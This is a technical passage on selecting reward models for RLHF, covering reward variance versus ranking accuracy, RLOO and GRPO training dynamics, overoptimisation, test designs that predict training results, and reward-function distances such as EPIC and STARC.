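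5. If the chosen model's curve falls, read the wrong answers with the highest scores to find out what it overrates. Then lower k, or hedge the selection if k must stay large.
6. Repeat the measurement whenever the policy or the mix of prompts changes.

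## Choosing a reward model to train a policy

Best-of-n uses only the order of a reward model's scores, so moving the scores closer together without reordering them doesn't change which answer it picks. Training also uses the gaps between scores. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly if the answers the policy usually writes all get nearly the same score.

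### How score gaps drive training

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. A simpler member is RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. It draws k answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

RLOO then raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. If two answers score 0.6 and 0.5, their advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. Scores of 6 and 5 would make the advantages ten times as large. If the two answers tie, the policy learns nothing from them.

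*Reward variance* measures how far apart these scores typically lie. For a policy $\pi$ and prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because only answers that the policy is likely to write count for much.

The effect is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, its average true reward $J$ on one prompt changes at the rate

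$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-\bar r)\,(r^*(y)-\bar r^*)$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $r^*$ the true reward, and the bars mark averages over the policy's answers. Each term multiplies a gap in the proxy reward by a gap in the true reward, so progress needs scores that are both spread out and roughly right.

This example reuses the four equally likely answers worth 10, 6, 5 and 0. Models A and B rank them as before, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from first place to last. Model C ranks them perfectly, but its scores are only a tenth as far apart.

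| Reward model | Scores for the answers worth 10, 6, 5, 0 | Accuracy | Reward variance | Initial rate | Value after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.72 | 6 |
| B | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 67% | 1.25 | 0.28 | 10 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 100% | 0.0125 | 0.10 | 10 |

The policy improves slowest at first when trained with the perfectly accurate model. It improves fastest at first with Model A but ends at the lowest value, so the best choice depends on how long training will last.

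### Three theorems about speed

Razin and colleagues study how long training takes to raise the average true reward by a chosen amount $\gamma$. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows gradient flow, an idealised process with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Their first theorem covers ordinary language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The time needed satisfies

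$$t_\gamma\ge\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\,1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J_{\max}^2}\cdot\bar V^{-1/3}$$

Here $\bar V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient, and $J_{\max}$ limits how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Dividing the variance by 8 doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the proxy is.

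The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks as reward variance falls. Training could still be fast if a small gradient grew quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink. The gradient therefore stays small, and the parameters can't move far in a short time.

The bound implies that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. It is also too loose to predict actual training times, because $8L^2$ alone is about 2 million for answers of up to 512 tokens.

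The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to reach the target, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can reach it quickly. Razin and colleagues build the slow model by putting all the scores in the right order but within a range of width $1/T$. The variance is then at most $1/T^2$, and the training time grows at least in proportion to $T$. The fast model gives the highest score to one answer that is good enough to meet the target, and ranks the others backwards with scores near zero. With 1,000 possible answers, it puts at most 0.2 per cent of pairs in the right order, but training soon moves the policy to the good answer. The training time is at most a constant divided by that answer's starting probability.

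This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The full theorem allows almost any accuracy for either model, so at nearly every level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. The inaccurate model also succeeds only because its top-ranked answer is correct.

The third theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the starting policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and each of two reward models gives 1 to a different one of them and −1 to everything else. If a policy writes the rewarded answer with probability $p$, the reward variance is $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.84 for $p=0.3$ but about 0.0004 for $p=0.0001$. A policy therefore learns quickly from the model that rewards an answer it already writes often, and very slowly from the other. No single ranking of reward models can be right for every starting policy, even when all the policies have the same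 average true reward.

If a policy samples a group of eight answers per prompt, the rarer answer would appear in fewer than one group in 1,000, and the scores would tie in all the others.

The second and third theorems assume a tabular policy, where training on one answer does not generalize to similar answers. A real language model uses the same parameters for all answers, so training on a common answer can also make a better, rarer one more likely. The theorems therefore show that extreme gaps are possible, but not that they will occur in practice.

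### The main experiment

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. They relabelled UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on it. For a chosen share of the prompts, they replaced the dataset's answers with on-policy ones, sampled from the starting policy.

They also made an artificial reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. It still ranked every pair correctly, but its scores on those prompts were nearly equal.

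To compare reward models' variances fairly, we need to put their scores on a common scale. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted each reward model's mean score and divided by its standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts.

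| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Off-policy accuracy is measured on the dataset's own answers, as in an ordinary benchmark. The model trained with no on-policy pairs scores highest on this measure, but it has the lowest on-policy accuracy of the five, measured on answers the policy writes. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy gave poor results and tended to cause overoptimisation.

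In RLOO training, the artificial model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

The next table gives the Pearson correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch. Accuracy is the average of on-policy and off-policy accuracy, and the last column averages this accuracy with reward variance. The first row is the main experiment, and the others repeat it with a smaller policy.

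| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Each correlation is calculated from six reward models. Fisher's transformation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83 and −0.91 to 0.61 for the correlation of −0.40. In the software used, one epoch covered only half of the training prompts, so these correlations apply to very early training.

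The artificial model accounts for much of the negative correlation because it combines perfect accuracy with a poor result. The Spearman correlation, which limits the influence of extreme cases, is +0.20. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and results depends on which reward models are compared.

The artificial model also provides most of the evidence that variance matters separately from on-policy accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, the two measures have a correlation of 0.999, so we cannot tell from the main experiment which of them helped. In the third experiment in the table, on-policy accuracy ranged from 57 to 70 per cent while all five variances lay between 0.685 and 0.755, and neither measure predicted the gains well.

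### Choosing among public reward models

A second set of experiments is closer to the choice a developer faces. Razin and colleagues trained six small policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, using each of four public reward models separately. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest average gain in gold reward for four policies, and GRM-Gemma-2-2B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B did so for one each. Several of these differences were within the variation between runs.

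RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training on it always raised the proxy reward most. But it had the lowest on-policy accuracy every time, and training on it produced the smallest gain in gold reward for four of the six policies.

The table uses their results to compare simple rules for choosing a reward model. It gives the average gain in gold reward, in standard deviations, that a developer would have got by applying each rule separately to each policy.

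| Rule | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 0.152 |
| Random choice | 0.171 |
| Highest off-policy accuracy | 0.177 |
| Highest *RewardBench* score | 0.181 |
| Highest average of variance and accuracy | 0.182 |
| Highest on-policy accuracy | 0.183 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 0.193 |

Choosing by variance alone would have been worse than choosing at random. The accuracy-based rules performed too similarly to rank. Choosing by accuracy also had an advantage here that a developer might not have, because ArmoRM both labelled the pairs and measured the final results.

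Variance is therefore more useful for ruling out a reward model that barely separates the policy's answers than for picking a winner.

### Longer training and rescaled scores

The advantage of a high-variance proxy can disappear as training continues. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer on a proxy, the gold reward sometimes fell, and it levelled off sooner than when they trained on the gold reward itself. This is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The longer the planned run, the more weight a developer should give to accuracy relative to variance.

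Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance but may not speed up real training. In the four-answer example, multiplying model C's scores by ten raises its initial rate from 0.10 to 0.97, the fastest of the three, but that calculation uses exact gradients. In real training, each gradient comes from a small sample of answers, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the sampling noise. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and found the same pattern of results. Their optimiser, Adam, may also help explain this, because it divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which largely cancels a uniform change of scale.

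Scaling up the scores also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Multiplying them by ten with $\lambda$ fixed shifts this balance as much as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. If larger scores seem to help, it may be because they let the policy move further from the reference policy.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), another common algorithm, rescales the scores of each prompt separately. It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

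$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_n)}$$

Scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 then give the same advantages as scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. This removes model C's disadvantage, and it should largely remove that of the artificial reward model in the main experiment too. But the division also scales up small, meaningless differences. If eight equally good answers have scores that differ only by random errors of 0.001, GRPO pushes the policy as hard as if the differences were large and real. Low variance then makes training noisy instead of slow, and tied scores still provide no signal.

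Razin and colleagues repeated three of their six public-model comparisons with GRPO. When the policy was Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, produced the largest gain in gold reward (0.131, compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others). For the other two policies, most differences between reward models were no larger than the variation between runs. These results give no reason to prefer a high-variance reward model when training with GRPO.

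### Replies and follow-ups

*MMR1* (2025) complements the first theorem with a lower bound on improvement. It proves that for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and it extends the analysis to GRPO. The proof leaves out the KL penalty and guarantees improvement only in the reward used for training. If that reward is a faulty proxy, high variance can also speed up the wrong changes.

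*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes stretching the scores within each group. The method finds the scores with the largest possible variance that keep the same mean, stay within fixed limits and never reverse the order of two answers. The best answers get the upper limit, the worst get the lower limit, and any others share one value in between. With limits of −1 and 1, four equally likely answers scoring 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 become 1, 1, −1 and −1. The variance rises from 0.025 to 1, but the best answer now ties with the second best.

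They compared this method with ordinary GRPO on a Pythia policy, using two of the public reward models that Razin and colleagues had tested and ArmoRM as the gold reward. Over four runs for each setting, this method gave a higher gold reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts. Yang and colleagues see this as support for the theory about variance. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation afterwards, which removes any overall increase in spread, so the benefit must come from the changed spacing between answers, perhaps because a single extreme score no longer dominates its group.

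Some of the spread in scores is also noise. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that separate reward models give widely varying scores to the same answer. If a developer added random noise with a variance of 1 to ArmoRM's normalised scores and normalised them again, the reward variance would rise from 0.256 to 0.63. On-policy accuracy would fall to about 65 per cent, assuming the scores are roughly normal. These figures nearly match those of the reward model trained entirely on on-policy pairs, but the added noise contains no information and makes every training step less reliable.

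Low variance can even be appropriate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry reward model can express disagreement among labellers only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A 55 to 45 split corresponds to a gap of 0.20, and a 90 to 10 split to a gap of 2.20. Widening the smaller gap would push the policy firmly towards a preference that nearly half of the labellers reject.

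How a developer combines several criteria also matters, because averaging can hide differences between answers. *Rubric* rewards score an answer on separate criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and often average the scores. An accurate but incomplete answer may then tie with a complete but inaccurate one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured the spread of such scores over 16 answers per prompt and found that the weighted average had a lower variance (0.10) than any of the five individual criteria.

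*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines which ranking errors harm policy-gradient training. Some are harmless or even helpful, so it proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually correlated better with results after RLHF than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation could still be weak, so they do not replace a trial run.

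### From sampled answers to a stopping point

A developer can start by repeating the measurements that Razin and colleagues made, using about 500 training prompts and ten answers to each from the initial policy. The temperature (which sets how random the sampling is) and the length limit should match those planned for training. Each candidate reward model scores all the answers, and the developer normalises its scores across the whole sample before calculating the variance for each prompt. The average variance alone can mislead. For the artificial model it was 0.111, even though half of the prompts gave almost no signal.

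The developer can also pair up the same answers to measure on-policy accuracy, with labels from people or, where possible, from a check of correctness. At an accuracy of 65 per cent, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points with 500 independent pairs and 1.1 with 2,000. It makes sense to drop the clearly less accurate candidates first, since high reward variance can't make up for wrong rankings. The developer can then drop any that, for most prompts, give all the answers nearly the same score.

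Short pilot runs can compare two or three remaining candidates, using the algorithm, group size and KL coefficient planned for the full run. Running each candidate at least twice gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance. If each pilot is a tenth of the length of the full run, two pilots for each of three candidates use about 60 per cent of the compute of one full run.

The developer should judge the pilots on held-out prompts, using a gold measure that plays no part in training. The measure could be human comparisons, verified answers or a stronger reward model built from different data. Comparing candidates at the same KL divergence, as well as after the same number of steps, helps show whether one is ahead only because its policy has moved further. An early lead isn't decisive, as the four-answer example showed with model A. If two candidates are close or their gold curves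 are about to cross, the developer should continue both pilots.

During the full run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and applies the gold measure to each. If the change between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1 per prompt, 500 prompts give a standard error of 0.045. This is small enough to detect a gain of 0.2 but not a drop of 0.02, so a single lower reading is a poor reason to stop. A sensible rule is to stop when the gold measure has failed to improve over several checkpoints while the proxy reward keeps rising, and to return to the best checkpoint. As with the choice of k in best-of-n, the reported result should come from prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint. If the gold measure is itself a reward model, human raters should also compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting policy, because the policy may have exploited errors that both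 reward models share.

Measuring variance and accuracy again on answers from later checkpoints can help explain why training has stalled. Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 work on updating reward models during training, note that scores within a group often become nearly identical late in training, as the policy's answers grow more alike. If variance is now very low but accuracy hasn't dropped, the policy may have little left to learn from the reward model. If variance is still high but on-policy accuracy has fallen, the policy is probably producing answers that the reward model misjudges, and further training is likely to do harm.

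## Building a test that predicts the decision

Pilot runs show how a reward model behaves in training, but they take too much compute for most developers to run them on more than a handful of candidates. Several research groups have therefore tried to redesign the initial, less compute-intensive test so that its scores predict training results better than ordinary pairwise accuracy does.

### Several answers to each prompt

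Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of the usual two and tried nine ways of scoring how a reward model ranked them. The table gives the Spearman correlation between some of these measures and the normalised drop ratio.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
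| Kendall correlation, five answers | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| ξ correlation, five answers | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Accuracy, original *RewardBench* pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

None of the gains is much larger than the uncertainty in the two-answer figures. For best-of-n, no five-answer measure did as well as the pairs already in *RewardBench*. The ξ correlation did best of the five-answer measures, but its standard form gives a perfectly reversed ranking the same value as a perfect one.

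The clearer benefit of using five answers per prompt is precision. Under the normal-noise model, with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, five answers to one prompt measure accuracy as precisely as 6.8 separate pairs. With 1,000 answers in total, 200 groups of five give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 500 pairs. Wen and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of answers, adding answers per prompt usually helped more than adding prompts.

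But labels usually account for most of the cost of a test. Sorting five answers can take seven human comparisons, and the same seven comparisons could label seven separate pairs, so five answers give no more precision for the money. Wen and colleagues simulated this trade-off with fallible labellers, who preferred the better of two answers 88 per cent of the time when the answers' gold rewards differed by 1. With the number of comparisons fixed, extra answers per prompt gave no significant advantage for PPO. They helped for best-of-n, but the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. Five answers per prompt are therefore most useful when labels are nearly free, such as when a program checks the answers.

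### Which answers to compare

The quality of the answers in a test pair matters too. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward, grouped neighbouring ranks into bins, and drew the chosen and rejected answers from different bins. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the chosen answers came from the middle ranks and the rejected ones from lower ranks. For PPO, it predicted results best when the chosen answers came from high ranks and the rejected ones from the middle. They attribute this to PPO moving the policy further towards answers with high gold rewards, which makes errors among good answers matter more.

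The PPO result agrees with the calculation by Zhang and colleagues, in which a strongly optimised policy draws most of its answers from the top of the ranking. The best-of-n result is harder to apply, because the top of the ranking matters most when n is large. These reward models also differed only in their share of randomly flipped labels, unlike the candidates a developer would compare.

The same limitation may explain a disagreement about whose answers to use in the test. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the answers of four language models, including the policy itself. For PPO, the policy's answers gave the highest correlation, 0.648, compared with 0.527 to 0.603 for the other three. For best-of-n, the policy's answers gave the lowest correlation of the four. Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found large differences between accuracy on the policy's answers and accuracy on other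 answers. Their reward models were trained on different mixtures of answers, so some had much more exposure to the policy's answers than others did. Candidates from different developers also differ in this way, which is a good reason to include the policy's answers in the test.

### Matching prompts and finding weak domains

For best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on one kind of prompt is the best, or nearly the best, predictor of results on that kind. This pattern does not hold for PPO, where accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with mathematics results. Accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts correlated more strongly with those results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because every update changes the whole policy. A test for PPO should therefore cover the full mixture of training prompts, even if the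 developer cares most about one subject.

The wording of the test prompts also matters for PPO. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the prompts, the test's Spearman correlation with PPO results fell steadily, while its correlation with best-of-n results was less sensitive. A developer who already has the training prompts can easily avoid this loss by sampling the test prompts from the same source and keeping them out of training.

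Some prompts can't show how good a reward model is. If a policy always answers a question correctly, any answer the reward model picks will be correct. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with a checkable answer and generally kept only prompts on which 10 to 90 per cent of the answers were correct.

Frick and colleagues also looked for a better way to combine results across domains. They split their human preference test into categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and rescaled each category's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across reward models. They then took a quantile of each reward model's category scores instead of the average, where quantile 0 is its worst category and quantile 1 its best. With accuracy as the metric, the correlation between these combined scores and the human votes on the trained policies peaked at 0.80, at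 a low quantile.

Judging reward models by their worst category instead of their average can reverse a choice. Suppose one model has a standardised score of 1 in five categories and −2 in the sixth, and another scores 0.3 in all six. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3, but the second has the higher worst score, 0.3 against −2.

Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. That is plausible for PPO, where the policy keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score. But their own policies learned by DPO from a fixed set of answers, so they had little opportunity to find weaknesses. The evidence is also weak. With only nine reward models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, and the quantile that gave this figure was the best of several tried on the same nine outcomes. Checking the worst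 category requires no new labels and can reveal a failure that an average hides, but it has not been shown to rank reward models better.

### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

A *generative reward model* writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, so a tester can check both. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reward model comparing a sympathetic answer with a clinical one, for a user whose presentation went terribly. The model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but gives the answer's use of bullet points as the reason. The verdict counts as a success under pairwise accuracy, but a policy trained on such verdicts might learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

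The check needs a reference explanation for every test pair. Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro, a large language model from Google, write these explanations, using human reviewers' comments for one test set and only the preference labels for the other two. Gemini-3-Pro then picked out the decisive points in each reference and judged whether the reward model's reasons contained them. The *fidelity score* is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons:

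$$\text{fidelity}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons})$$

On HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, two generative reward models had almost the same accuracy, 74.7 per cent for RRM-32B and 74.1 per cent for Qwen3-14B. But RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B, so their fidelity scores were 30.6 and 44.5 respectively. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train a small policy with PPO. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained on Qwen3-14B kept improving on a set of benchmarks, while the one trained on RRM-32B got worse.

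Across all the reward models that they used for training, the fidelity score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's average benchmark result. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38. These figures come from just seven reward models, four of which Lai and colleagues had trained themselves. The published scores make it possible to recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B:

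| Test set | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Human preferences from Chatbot Arena | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

So most of the contrast comes from one reward model. Fidelity still has the higher correlation among the other six, but six models are too few to establish a difference of this size. Two of the six had also been trained to give reasons that match such references, and they produced the best policy in their respective size groups. Other effects of that training may explain their success. In one of the remaining comparisons, a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on verdicts had lower fidelity on HelpSteer3 than the original Qwen3-14B (40.1 against 44.5), but its policy did slightly better (59.4 against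 59.1).

Gemini-3-Pro is also an imperfect judge of reasons. When Lai and colleagues tested it as a reward model, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on every test set, as expected given that it had written the references. Compared with human judgements on 53 examples, its judgements had an F1 of 0.90. A preference can also have more than one valid reason, so the check may reject a sound reason that the reference leaves out. The check can't be applied to ordinary reward models, which output only a number. For generative ones, it can catch a bad candidate that accuracy misses, as with RRM-32B.

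### Predicting overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues drew curves of gold reward against KL divergence. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turn such curves into a single number. Let $x$ be the square root of the KL divergence under best-of-n. They fit the formula $x(\alpha-\beta x)$ once to the true reward of the selected answers, giving a curve $f$, and once to the proxy reward, giving $g$. Their measure is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

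$$\text{degree of overoptimisation}=\frac{\int_0^{x_{\max}}|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{x_{\max}}f(x)\,dx}$$

A value of zero means the proxy reward tracks the true reward exactly. If both curves have $\alpha=1$, with $\beta=0.2$ for the true reward and 0.05 for the proxy, the value is 0.36 when the curves run up to n = 1,024. The difference is meaningful only if the two rewards share a scale.

Kim and colleagues measured this for 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. The degree of overoptimisation had an $r^2$ (squared Pearson correlation) above 0.7 with PPO results. It also strongly predicted best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems, but that correlation is partly built in, because the true-reward curve used to measure overoptimisation already includes the result at n = 64. The link was also strong on a separate set of Chinese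 college entrance problems, which is better evidence for best-of-n.

Scoring 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems takes 512,000 model runs per candidate, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a small test that would predict the result. The table shows seven of them, with the $r^2$ between test scores and the degree of overoptimisation for two policies.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Reward model succeeds if | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
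|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by a human | 1, by GPT-4 before RLHF | correct one scores higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, by GPT-4 before RLHF | correct one scores higher | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | correct one scores higher | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | correct one beats all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, from random models | correct one beats all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
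| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | every correct one beats every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | each pair counts separately | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The mathematics part of *RewardBench* uses the first design, and its scores are almost useless for predicting overoptimisation. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, while rewritten ones average 407. The wrong solutions from GPT-4 are also wordy, so a reward model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones by style or length without checking the mathematics. Drawing the wrong solutions from several models helped much more than restyling one of them. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* supports the same two changes, similar-looking solutions and one-to-many comparisons, and reports that its scores predict the results of optimised policies better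 than *RewardBench* scores do.

The three-against-three test needs only about 3,000 scores for 500 problems. In its strict form, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, which leaves much more room to tell reward models apart than a test of pairs does. But the differences among the best designs are too small to interpret. With 14 reward models, an $r^2$ of 0.94 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.83 to 0.98, which includes 0.89.

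Kim and colleagues warn against designing a test solely to match their measure of overoptimisation. One design had an $r^2$ of nearly 0.9 with that measure but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another design reached 0.83 with PPO results. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law. The advice is sensible because a measure based on best-of-n can't capture everything about PPO, but the difference between 0.83 and 0.74 could be chance.

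They then tried the three-against-three design on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. For code, it predicted results better than *RewardBench* and RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. For safety, its Spearman correlation exceeded 0.6, but $r^2$ was not significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results, so a design that works in one subject needs to be checked again in another.

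### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to compare the reward model directly with the true reward, without training a policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) for agents that act over many steps. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$, and let $\delta$ be the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards.

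EPIC first removes differences between reward functions that can't change which policy is best. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds $\delta\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. The corrected reward is

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\left[\delta R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\delta R(S,A,S')\right]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the prompt is the state and $\delta$ is 0. The correction then just subtracts the average score of the answers to each prompt.

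The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of situations, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 if the corrected rewards differ only in scale and 1 if they are exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy that is best for the learned reward loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\delta}\,D$$

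of true reward, compared with the best policy. Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true reward. $K$ is a number large enough that neither policy, at any step, reaches any situation more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution does.

The bound is very loose for language models. Under the normal-noise model, a reward model with 90 per cent accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward and a distance of 0.16. If the true reward has size 1, the bound is 2.5 times K. Even with K = 1, this exceeds the gain of 1.77 that a perfect reward model achieves with best-of-16. If the best policy always gives an answer that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the coverage distribution, K is 1,000 and the bound is 2,500.

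Coverage also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on small control tasks, including one in which a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on random movements, Mirage had a distance of 0.017 from the true reward, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. Yet the agent trained on the learned reward was nearly expert, with a return of −5.6, while the agent trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. When the coverage distribution mixed random and expert movements, the distance of Mirage rose to 0.397, which revealed the problem. Similarly, if a reward model gives a top score to a rare bad answer, a distance can detect the error only if the test includes that answer.

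*STARC* (2023) criticises the EPIC bound for measuring loss in absolute terms. A loss of 0.1 is 1% of the range if policies' true rewards run from 0 to 10, but all of it if they run from 0 to 0.1. The paper proves that EPIC gives no bound on regret relative to this range, and no lower bound on worst-case regret. STARC distances put both rewards in a standard form, rescale them to the same size, and measure the distance between them. They bound worst-case regret from above and below, relative to the range of attainable reward.

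Calculating either distance requires the true reward, which nobody can write down for human preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large human dataset. If the stand-in's distance from the true reward is at most $\varepsilon$, a candidate's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ is unknown, because calculating it also requires the true reward. Under the normal-noise model, a stand-in with 75 per cent accuracy would have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.38, more than twice the distance between a reward model with 90 per cent accuracy and the true reward.

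*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It standardises the scores of a proxy and a gold reward model and compares their distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that can detect differences among high rewards that an average hides. This method also needs a gold reward model, and two reward models can have identical score distributions while ranking the answers differently. Where the true reward is available, as in mathematics, a best-of-k curve measures the decision more directly.

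### Weaknesses the studies share

Researchers often try many measures and report the ones that correlate best with the results. With nine reward models, a useless measure correlates above 0.6 about 4 per cent of the time. Among 16 unrelated useless measures, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.6 is about 51 per cent. Measures of the same reward models are usually related, which lowers this chance but does not eliminate it. The remedy is to choose the measure first and then test it on new reward models and training runs.

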